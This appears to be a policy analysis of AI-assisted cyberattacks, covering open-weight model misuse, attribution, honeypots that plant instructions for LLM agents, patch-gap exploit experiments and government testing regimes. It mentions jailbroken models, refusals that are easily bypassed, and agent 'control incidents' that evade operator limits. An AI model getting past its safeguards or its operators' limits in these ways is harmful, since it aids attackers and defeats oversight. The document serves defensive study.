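Defenders can look for malware of this kind by watching for programs that unexpectedly contact AI services. They can also look for the commands it runs. Splunk's *Analytics Story* recommends flagging bursts of system-information commands followed by mass copying of files into LAMEHUG's folder. This can work whichever model wrote the commands, but it doesn't identify the model.

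When malware calls a closed model, the provider can act against it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that used Google's Gemini to operate infected phones. Google disabled the assets behind it.

### Confirmed uses of DeepSeek in 2026

The best-documented case comes from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. A Chinese-speaking hacker connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a free program that lets a model run commands, and controlled it through the messaging app Telegram.

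In a session from 7 May, DeepSeek first tried to exploit Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 servers running the software, but the one vulnerable server didn't have the settings the exploit needed. DeepSeek then searched for a better flaw and chose one in n8n, a program for automating office work, partly because its published exploit was popular on GitHub. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 Chinese servers running n8n and found three vulnerable versions, but couldn't break into any of them.

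The hacker did better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. So this case confirms that an attacker used DeepSeek, but not that DeepSeek made the attacks more successful.

Unit 42 learned all this because the agent, responding to a Telegram command, started a file server in the hacker's home directory, which accidentally exposed the settings, target lists and session logs to the internet. The hacker had been using DeepSeek through the company's own API, so DeepSeek may also have had records of the campaign. Before Unit 42 got in touch, OpenAI had found and disabled an account that it believes the same hacker used.

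The hacker had also set up GLM-5, Kimi, Qwen and MiniMax models in another tool, but Unit 42 found only two sessions there. That is evidence of interest in GLM and Kimi, but not of an attack using them.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, has obtained scripts and logs from several groups linked to the Chinese government. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that one group used DeepSeek to write exploits and another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. In a third case, TeamT5 thought the model was probably DeepSeek. The company had recorded no incident involving Kimi K3, which it believes is too expensive for hackers to run.

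TeamT5 also says state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using AI for routine work. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the increase came from AI, let alone from open-weight models.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMEHUG, July 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder | Hugging Face's API | Malware sample |
| Hermes campaign, May 2026 (Unit 42) | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's API | Hacker's exposed files |
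| Chinese state-linked groups, 2026 (NDTV) | DeepSeek | Unclear | Scripts and logs |

None of these cases clearly involves an attacker running a large open-weight model on their own hardware, which would be the hardest kind of misuse to detect.

### Forum talk and unidentified models

The evidence about GLM-5.2 is much weaker. Within about a week of its release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past its refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Several security companies told Axios what attackers could do with it, but none described a confirmed attack. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security, who had seen the forum discussions, said many of the AI-generated exploits in circulation weren't very good.

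Forum advertisements can be false, so counting them can overstate open-weight misuse. Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit, was advertised as a private, self-hosted AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google found services of this type relied on jailbroken commercial models.

Investigators who examine a real attack may still be unable to identify the AI model used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit and was highly confident that criminals had developed it with AI. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, but many other models could have produced code with these features.

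Attackers' own files don't always show which model they used. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes logs of an agent exploring the ministry's network in July. The logs show that the agent program was Hermes, but Hermes works with many models.

### What hosting records and fast attacks can show

According to Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, GLM-5.2 can run on eight Nvidia H200 chips. An attacker who rents these chips leaves payment and connection records with a cloud company. The records could help investigators who already have a suspect or a server address. They are less useful for finding unknown attackers, because many legitimate customers rent the same chips and the cloud company doesn't normally see customers' prompts.

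A very fast attack may indicate that the attacker used AI, but not which model. Criminals using Claude went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and criminals using an equally capable open-weight model might have taken about as long. A rise in the total number of attacks is even harder to interpret, since it could also reflect newly published flaws or better detection.

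Anthropic adds that an attack's technical sophistication is no longer a good guide to who is behind it, because criminals and lone activists now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. Knowing which model was used wouldn't identify the attacker either, because anyone can download DeepSeek.

### Decoy servers

Some decoys imitate a badly secured AI server. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, doesn't require a password by default, and researchers have counted roughly 175,000 copies exposed to the internet. Attackers can connect their agents to these servers and get free computing that is hard to trace. The server doesn't carry over context between requests, so the agent has to send its complete instructions with each one, and whoever runs the decoy can read them.

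Zenity Labs caught three operators this way in spring 2026. One sent a 140,000-character prompt and directed the agent at a French auction site. In June the security company Sysdig watched someone develop an automated hacking tool on an exposed server for more than eight hours. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that the tool requested small DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models and a version of Llama with its refusals removed. All the tool's targets were practice systems, so the developer may not have been a criminal. A month earlier, Sysdig had investigated a real break-in by an AI agent. Because the agent's model ran elsewhere, Sysdig could see only what the agent did.

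These decoys attract people looking for free computing, so they will miss a government with its own chips. Their raw totals can also mislead. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026, but these included attacks on the servers themselves, so the figure isn't a count of AI-run hacking.

Other decoys imitate the victim. The decoy in Reworr and Volkov's *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) contained planted instructions that a language model might follow and an ordinary attack script would ignore. The paper also measured response times. Its test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, much faster than a person could, so timing can distinguish machines from people. Most ordinary bots also answered that quickly, so timing doesn't distinguish AI agents from simple scripts.

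Newer agents are better at ignoring planted instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead uses decoys that require the attacker to write something to get what they offer. For example, a decoy might offer passwords but first require the model's name and a written explanation of a system change. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, so a classifier compares the text with samples from known models.

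The researchers measure how useful such a request is by how differently two attackers' set-ups respond to it:

δ = average of TV(P, Q) over all pairs of set-ups

P and Q describe how often each set-up gives each possible answer. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if the set-ups have no answers in common. Suppose one model begins its explanation with a date 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time. For that detail alone, TV is 0.6, and a defender who thought the two models equally likely could correctly guess which one wrote a single answer 80% of the time.

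In tests with 15 models, the full system identified the right one about 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still partly revealed which model they ran on through their writing. But the classifier picks the closest match from the models it covers, so it could misidentify a new release or a model that an attacker has retrained.

Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite an AI hacking agent that recognised 97% of open-source decoys when its prompt listed what to look for, compared with 19% without the list. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on decoys and language models, concludes that AI-driven attackers can recognise decoys automatically. An attacker targeting a particular ministry may also never touch a decoy placed elsewhere.

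### Few attackers, or poor visibility?

Saxe argues that closed providers' logging had discouraged hackers from using AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed this obstacle in June. If he is right, attackers who switch to open-weight models will disappear from the providers' reports, and a fall in the number of banned accounts could reflect that switch rather than fewer attacks.

Some evidence suggests that many attackers hadn't switched to open-weight models by the summer. Anthropic's cases run to August and include criminals who stole Claude keys and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. They probably wouldn't have done this if they thought a free model was just as good. But Anthropic is more likely to see, and so report, attackers who still want Claude.

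How much a lack of known cases proves depends on how likely investigators are to discover each one. Suppose N groups use a particular model and investigators have a probability q of discovering each group and identifying its model. If the groups are independent, the chance of finding none is

(1 − q)^N

If q, the chance of noticing any one group, is 50%, there is only a 3% chance that five groups all escape notice. If q is 1%, there is a 37% chance that a hundred groups all escape notice.

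For careful attackers with their own hardware, q is probably low, since Unit 42 relied on a hacker's mistake. Careless attackers are more informative because they can expose their files whichever model they use. In the files Unit 42 found, the hacker used DeepSeek for the work and barely used GLM or Kimi, which fits TeamT5's account. So relatively few careless attackers had probably moved to GLM or Kimi by mid-2026. This is weak evidence about skilled state groups, and even weaker evidence about GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out later.

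**The most direct way to measure visibility is to stage attacks.** A government could hire testers to attack consenting organisations using open-weight models run on private machines, without telling the defenders which models the testers were using. The share of attacks in which defenders noticed the intrusion and named the right model would estimate q.

Decoys could provide a second measurement alongside incident reports. If they recorded many agents but almost none running GLM, that would suggest few opportunistic attackers used it. If decoys often recorded agents running GLM but incident reports never mentioned it, poor visibility would better explain its absence from the reports.

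Investigators could also estimate the total number of groups by comparing two sources, a method biologists use for animal populations. If decoys catch n₁ groups, exposed files reveal n₂, and m groups appear in both, the total is roughly n₁n₂/m. With 40 groups in decoys, 25 in exposed files and 5 in both, the estimate is 200, of which 140 are still unknown. The true number could well be higher, because careless groups are more likely to appear in both sources.

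Tracking groups after a provider bans them would also help. If their attacks continue at the same pace, they have probably switched to another model or regained access to the old one.

None of this will work well unless incident reports record the same few facts:

- the model and version, and whether investigators know this from logs or are guessing from the style of the code
- whether the model ran on its developer's service, another company's servers, stolen access or the attackers' own machines
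- which parts of the attack the model carried out, and which of them succeeded
- when the attackers first used the model, so that others can measure the time from release to misuse
- whether investigators looked for signs of AI and found none.

Investigators are most likely to leave out the last of these, because it seems to add nothing to an individual report. But ten attacks with GLM would be half of the cases in 20 thorough investigations and only 0.5% of those in 2,000.

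## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

By the time investigators find an attack built with a new open-weight model, defenders' time to prepare for that model's skills has already run out. For browser exploits, defenders had about 143 days, from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to around 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. A well-staffed software maker could fix hundreds of flaws in that time and deliver the fixes to its users. But volunteers couldn't fix most of the flaws that AI found in open-source software, and many factories and hospitals probably couldn't install even the fixes that existed.

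### Six steps in 143 days

Defenders have to notice the new capability, get access to a model that has it, find the flaws, fix them, ship the fixes and get users to install them. What remains is their margin:

time to spare = window − (notice + access + find + fix + ship + install)

Published figures cover the last three steps for well-run software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme to give selected defenders Mythos Preview, puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports a median wait of 19 days for the release of 18 Firefox fixes from early 2026. It also reports that Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for updating companies' computers, forces a restart on day 11. Together these steps take 44 days.

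Anthropic's launch partners had access from the first day, so they had 99 days to find a flaw. Davison (2026) reported on 5 June, in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, that the company had admitted more organisations. An organisation that joined then had about 40 days. These figures are rough because they combine times from different products and follow a single flaw, whereas a team with a thousand flaws also has to work through a queue.

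Installation can take far longer than 11 days. Xiao and colleagues single out industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected gadgets, which often have fixed maintenance dates, firmware that only the vendor can change, or guarantees of uninterrupted service. They give no typical delays, but as a hypothetical example, suppose factories each stop for maintenance once a year, with the stops spread evenly over the year. Even if someone found the flaw on the first day of the window and shipped the fix 33 days later, only 110 days would remain, and about 30% of the factories would stop in time to install it.

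Delays in installing patches did great damage even before AI could write exploits. In 2017, the WannaCry attack locked up computers around the world 59 days after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited.

### Firefox, close to the best case

Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox in April 2026. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows 20 to 30 fixes a month through 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026. If January was like the months before it, Mozilla fixed about as many flaws in April as the 360 to 500 it had fixed in the previous 14 months.

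Mythos Preview found about 300 of the 423 flaws, including 271 that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them. Mozilla doesn't build exploits to check its ratings, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get past Firefox's layers of protection, so the 180 flaws weren't each a way to take over a computer.

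Mozilla could move this fast partly because it had started before Mythos Preview arrived. In February it began searching with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, and it built a system to test the findings, remove duplicates and track each fix. The engineers then only had to swap in the new model. More than 100 people contributed code, and Firefox downloads updates automatically. Few software projects have all of these advantages.

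Even so, Firefox 159 appeared on 27 October with fixes for 167 flaws, 108 of them high severity, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026). That total isn't comparable with older ones, because Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found itself and now lists each separately (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). But the fixes show that two months after the window closed, one of the best-defended programs in the world still had serious flaws for AI to find.

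### Glasswing found far more flaws than anyone fixed

By 22 May, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. In its update, Anthropic did not say how many of these the partners had fixed, but it reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Krebs on Security's *Patch Tuesday, May 2026 Edition* (2026) also reports that Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Oracle were fixing near-record numbers of bugs or releasing patches faster.

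The record is clearer for open-source software, which Anthropic searches itself and counts separately. Its public dashboard shows how many flaws it has reported to the people who maintain each project and how many it knows they have fixed. The May figures are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which relayed them to a security mailing list, and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026). The September figure is from the security company VulnCheck, which has followed Anthropic's project critically in several articles, including *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

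| Dashboard reading | Flaws reported | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May (Coopersmith) | 1,596 | 97 |
| 8 September (VulnCheck) | – | 421 |
| 2 November (Anthropic) | 5,087 | 629 |

In the November figures, 12% of reported flaws had a fix. This is a little unfair to the maintainers, who had received many of the reports only in the previous two months. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May give a fairer measure. Even if all 421 fixes made by early September were for flaws in that group, maintainers had fixed at most about a quarter of them after three and a half months.

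In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. The first was that it was still early in the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw becomes public, but this no longer applied in September. The second was that some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the true share of flaws fixed could be above a quarter. The third was that maintainers had too much to do, which several had confirmed by asking Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

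A longer lag wouldn't have changed this much. The November reading came almost seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, at the long end of AISI's measured range for the lag in cyber skill. In the extra time since early September, maintainers had fixed 208 more flaws, but more than 4,400 reported flaws remained open. At that pace of about 3.8 a day, clearing the list would take over three years. Many of those flaws are minor and some reports are wrong, so not all of them need fixing, but the length of the queue matters more here than a month or two of lag.

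The reported flaws come from a longer list of 37,966 possible ones. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Because human review is so slow, Anthropic launched a scanner in October that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the lead maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, a volunteer, had to read 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. This doesn't refute the 94% figure, because curl is only one heavily audited program and the figure also counts real bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix.

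VulnCheck puts the number of fixes even lower, at 217, because it counts the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger instead of using the dashboard's total. The ledger is probably incomplete. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, although a flaw can have an entry before it has a fix. The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as findings that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck seems to misread these as evidence that other people find the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

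A stronger point in VulnCheck's favour is that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 flaws. Most of the flaws may never have been very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the useful ones first. Investigators also miss many attacks, so two is a minimum.

None of these figures counts installed fixes. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a fix from the maintainers doesn't guarantee that many users have installed it. We don't know how many dangerous flaws had been removed by 28 August from computers in use, which is the number that matters most for judging the window. For the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported, it must be lower than the number of fixes.

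### A second clock, measured in days

Attackers can start studying a fix as soon as it appears in public code. The patch gap is the time from then until the fix reaches users. During that time, even people who install every update promptly are still running the flawed version. Attackers can get in if

time to build an exploit < time to ship the fix + time to install it

This comparison doesn't include the lag between closed and open-weight models. A longer lag delays the day when anyone with a downloaded model can try to turn a fix into an exploit. From then on, defenders have days to install each new fix before attackers can exploit the flaw it reveals. Rushing to fix flaws before that day can even make defense harder, since attackers could study each of the 423 fixes Mozilla made in April.

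Building an exploit from a fix used to be slow. Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, in which attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 flaws. Xiao and colleagues then measured how fast AI models could do the same work with their safeguards off.

| | Firefox | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the models studied | 18 | 21 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |
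| Working exploits by Opus 4.8, the best public model in the test | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours, while half of the fixes had taken 19 days or more to reach users. Windows exploits were harder to write because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, but each full exploit still cost only about $2,000.

These tests left out some of the work of a real attack. The Firefox test covered the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, without the browser's other protections. The Windows exploits worked only for someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. A criminal would also have to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

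The Windows results still give organisations a reason to rethink which patches can wait. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, assuming that a human expert would do the work. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely".

### GLM-5.3 and six Firefox releases

Few attackers could have repeated these results in June, but by October anyone could download GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap. The experiment used the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. The model was given only what was public on each release date, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

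GLM-5.3 built a working attack on all six. If someone visited a malicious web page, the attacker could read files on their computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took between 12 and 48 hours. The researchers told the model that the work was a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other provider blocked it.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment, which comes to at least $17,000 per successful release. A second campaign could reuse much of that work, so $1,000 is closer to what a well-prepared group would pay each time.

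The six-out-of-six result is also less general than it sounds, because the attacks on the most recent versions weren't independent successes. They all relied on the same second flaw, which wasn't public. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159. Attacks of this kind should now be harder, at least until someone finds another flaw to use in its place.

Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on similar attempts against Google's Chrome, but GLM-5.3 produced no working attack. Kumari reports that Anthropic's cheap exploit with GLM-5.3-Flash used a Chrome flaw, but starting from known flaws is easier than attacking the current version. Ament and colleagues don't find GLM-5.3's failure very reassuring, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro might succeed.

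Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla also found evidence that GLM-5.3 can use some fixes to exploit flaws discovered by stronger models. A weaker model can thus benefit from a stronger model's findings if they appear in public code before users have the update.

### What faster updates can do

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Suppose each fix becomes public at a random moment and ships with the next release, and an attacker needs 48 hours to turn it into an exploit. With a release every four weeks, attackers would have a working exploit for an average of 12 days before users could get the fix. Weekly releases would cut that average to just under two days.

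That is a big improvement, but the attacker is still ready before the release for 71% of the fixes he can exploit, or 93% if he needs only 12 hours. Users who don't restart their browsers are exposed for longer.

Weekly releases alone are therefore not enough, and releasing much faster is difficult because a browser needs several days of testing. Mozilla has resumed keeping some tests secret until a fix ships, because a test written to check a fix can reveal how the flaw works. It also plans to stagger its fixes so that the dangerous periods for different layers of the browser's protection don't overlap. An attacker who learned of a flaw in one layer from a fix would then have to find a flaw in another layer without such help. Mozilla hasn't announced when it will start staggering fixes.

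Secrecy gives closed-source software some protection, but Anthropic's Windows results suggest that this protection is shrinking. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can get similar results with compiled programs, though it expects the threat to grow as these models improve.

None of this helps machines that get updates once a year. Their patch gap is already much longer than any attacker needs, so an extra month of lag between closed and open-weight models makes little difference. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of flaws instead, by rewriting critical code in memory-safe languages and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. Mozilla has some evidence that this works. While reviewing Mythos Preview's attempts to break out of Firefox's sandbox, Mozilla's engineers saw the model try one route many times and fail because of an earlier design change.

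### Who got the head start

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that AI will favour defenders in the long run. Attackers could once spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. According to Mozilla, they lose that advantage once AI can find every flaw a human expert could, because defenders can then find the same flaws cheaply and remove them.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, was more pessimistic about the near term. In an April memo, covered in IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026), it warned that attackers would benefit disproportionately because organisations had not designed their patching for so many flaws. The two views are compatible. Mozilla writes its own code and can send updates straight to its users, while most of the people the Alliance advises have to install other companies' patches, so every flaw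 found adds to their work.

Access to Mythos Preview followed a similar pattern. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reports that over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could share up to $100 million in usage credits, and that Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Small software companies, local governments and most hospitals weren't on these lists.

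Choosing large software makers was still a sensible way to use a short window. A fix in Windows, Linux or Firefox protects millions of people who never had access to the model, as long as they install the fix. That choice helps users of specialised products less, such as a water utility's control software, because the makers of those products may have had neither access to the model nor a team like Mozilla's.

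Defenders outside the programme could still fix flaws with public models. Anthropic reports that customers of its code-scanning product used Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had fixed by November, mainly because these customers were companies repairing their own code with paid staff, and the model made little difference. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If that is right, anyone could have started searching before April, and the window mattered mainly for exploits.

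Small defenders have also had GLM-5.3 since August. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued for releasing it by saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, not only the customers of a few closed-model companies. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 successfully during the July break-in, although The Next Web quotes a critic who thinks the company's chief executive overstated what this means for other attacks.

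Z.ai also let selected security partners use GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, according to Axios. But they had only two weeks, which is the average time it takes to write one fix for a serious flaw. Releasing and installing the fix takes more time.

Small defenders gain more from an open-weight model when they can change the software they use. A three-person company can search its own code for flaws with GLM-5.3 and fix them the same day. A clinic with an old scanner might find a flaw just as easily, but it would have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it, while an attacker with the same model could exploit it without waiting. jyn.dev, a software developer's blog, therefore urges governments to fund the deployment of fixes rather than the search for more flaws, starting with hospitals and local governments.

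## Who monitors, with what powers, and what a warning should trigger

Government testers in the United States and Britain rely on developers' permission to examine the most capable closed models. The European Union has legal powers to test models, but no law can recall weights that people have already copied. A warning about open-weight models is therefore most useful to people who can act before the weights are released, such as developers, customers with early access to a restricted model, and organisations that have to fix their software.

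| Who | What they can test | Basis | Time to publish | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Closed models with safeguards off, any published weights | Voluntary agreements | 1–5 weeks | Models that developers don't offer |
| NSA (US) | Leading models before their first outside release | Executive order, voluntary for developers | Tests are classified | Unreleased foreign models |
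| AISI (UK) | Much the same as CAISI | Voluntary access | 1–3 weeks for recent tests | Models that developers don't offer |
| AI Office (EU) | General-purpose models on the EU market | AI Act | No deadline | Purely internal models |
| Chinese authorities | Chinese developers' models and training data | Chinese law | Little published | Closed American models before release |
| Developers | Their own models from the first day, rivals' published ones | Ownership | About a month for GLM-5.3 | What people do with downloaded copies |
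| Epoch AI, Irregular | Published weights and anything on sale | No permission needed | 1–2 months for GLM-5.3 | Restricted models, unless invited |

### American agencies test by invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let CAISI test their models, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reports. Developers may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The five companies don't include Meta, Nvidia or Reflection AI, which all publish American open-weight models.

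CAISI does this on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now filling in, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The government has renamed it CAISSI because President Trump told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but most of its published work carries the old name.

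Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the most sensitive decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The NSA's director uses a classified test of cyber skill to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to trusted partners. The order creates no power to license models or approve their release.

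Thirty days of early access would be a real gain. If Anthropic had given the government this access to Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model from about 8 March, 173 days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, compared with the 143 days the public had. But the extra month helps only if the testers pass on what they learn.

The voluntary framework is hard to judge from outside. The White House finished it on 3 August but didn't disclose the text, the metrics or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). As of 10 September, it still hadn't published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take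 part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Since then the administration has mostly relied on companies to police themselves. On 29 September six of them signed a one-page accord promising audits and risk reviews (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026). They agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by 31 January (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). An auditor might well notice a dangerous new skill early, but these milestones don't include reporting it to the government.

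Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose report on AI's risks is due in February, told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Guidance from three federal agencies asks developers to share details of "control incidents", in which an AI agent gets around its operator's limits without being told to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* notes that the request also covers near misses. Such reports could reveal new attack skills, as the Hugging Face break-in did, but a well-behaved model with the same skills would cause no incidents to report.

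### Britain, Japan and the national cyber agencies

The British government set up AISI without the legal power to demand access to a model. Its budget, roughly $80 million by the Associated Press comparison, largely makes up for this, because it pays for expert testing that developers get in return for access. AISI published its Zero Energy results 18 days after testing GPT-6.2 Astra. It took longer to share its figures on the lag, publishing its first analysis only in July 2026, although its internal measurements went back to models from early 2025. People outside government who were planning around the lag in 2025 therefore did not have the best measurements of it.

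Once the weights are public, smaller countries can run their own tests without anyone's permission. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, about two months after the weights came out, and found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). CAISI's assessment had come about three weeks after the release.

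The national cyber agencies' job is to turn these results into advice and orders. Britain's NCSC did this with the Zero Energy results. Its American equivalent, CISA, can order civilian federal agencies to patch their systems, but private hospitals and factories can ignore its advice on AI. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI models were only months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion about how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

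### What EU law requires of open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's ordinary paperwork, but not from these duties. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Its AI Office can demand access to a model and evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model had been released openly, a recall would remove the official download but not the copies people had already downloaded.

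The computing threshold may also miss some of the models that matter. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai would have had to train it on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. The later reinforcement learning also counts toward that total, but Z.ai hasn't published how much compute it used. So the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview at complete exploits may fall below the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model because of its capabilities, but somebody has to measure them first.

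### Chinese and American rules on releasing weights

Beijing has more power over Chinese developers than anyone else does. Since August 2023, it has required many generative AI services offered to the public in China to register and undergo security assessments. Those rules cover services inside China, so they don't obviously apply to weights that foreigners download. Separate rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within two days, so Chinese officials may learn early about flaws that AI finds in them.

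Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of security data appear to have been the companies' own decisions. Chinese officials may have privately encouraged these steps, but neither company has said so.

American developers are also free to publish model weights. The executive order rules out using the NSA's review as a permit system, and export law generally doesn't cover information that its owner has already made public. The Biden administration's controls on model weights would have exempted open ones, and the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind those controls.

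### Testers with a stake in the result

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American companies. Fortune (2026) reports that when the department eased its restrictions on Anthropic in June, its spokesman said the aim was to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI". In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Some people think this arrangement could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear it will lead to findings being softened or buried.

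CAISI's figures don't look skewed to exaggerate the American lead. Kumari reports that CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier in cyber skill, a shorter lag than Epoch AI's six to seven months. A department that wanted tougher controls on China might prefer a short lag, so it isn't clear which way any bias would run. CAISI's choice of what to publish is more worrying. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress was asking why. Yet its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September. Both could be true if the research CAISI stopped publishing was mainly about American models. Its reports on V4, GLM-5.2, K3 and GLM-5.3 all assess Chinese models and use American ones for comparison.

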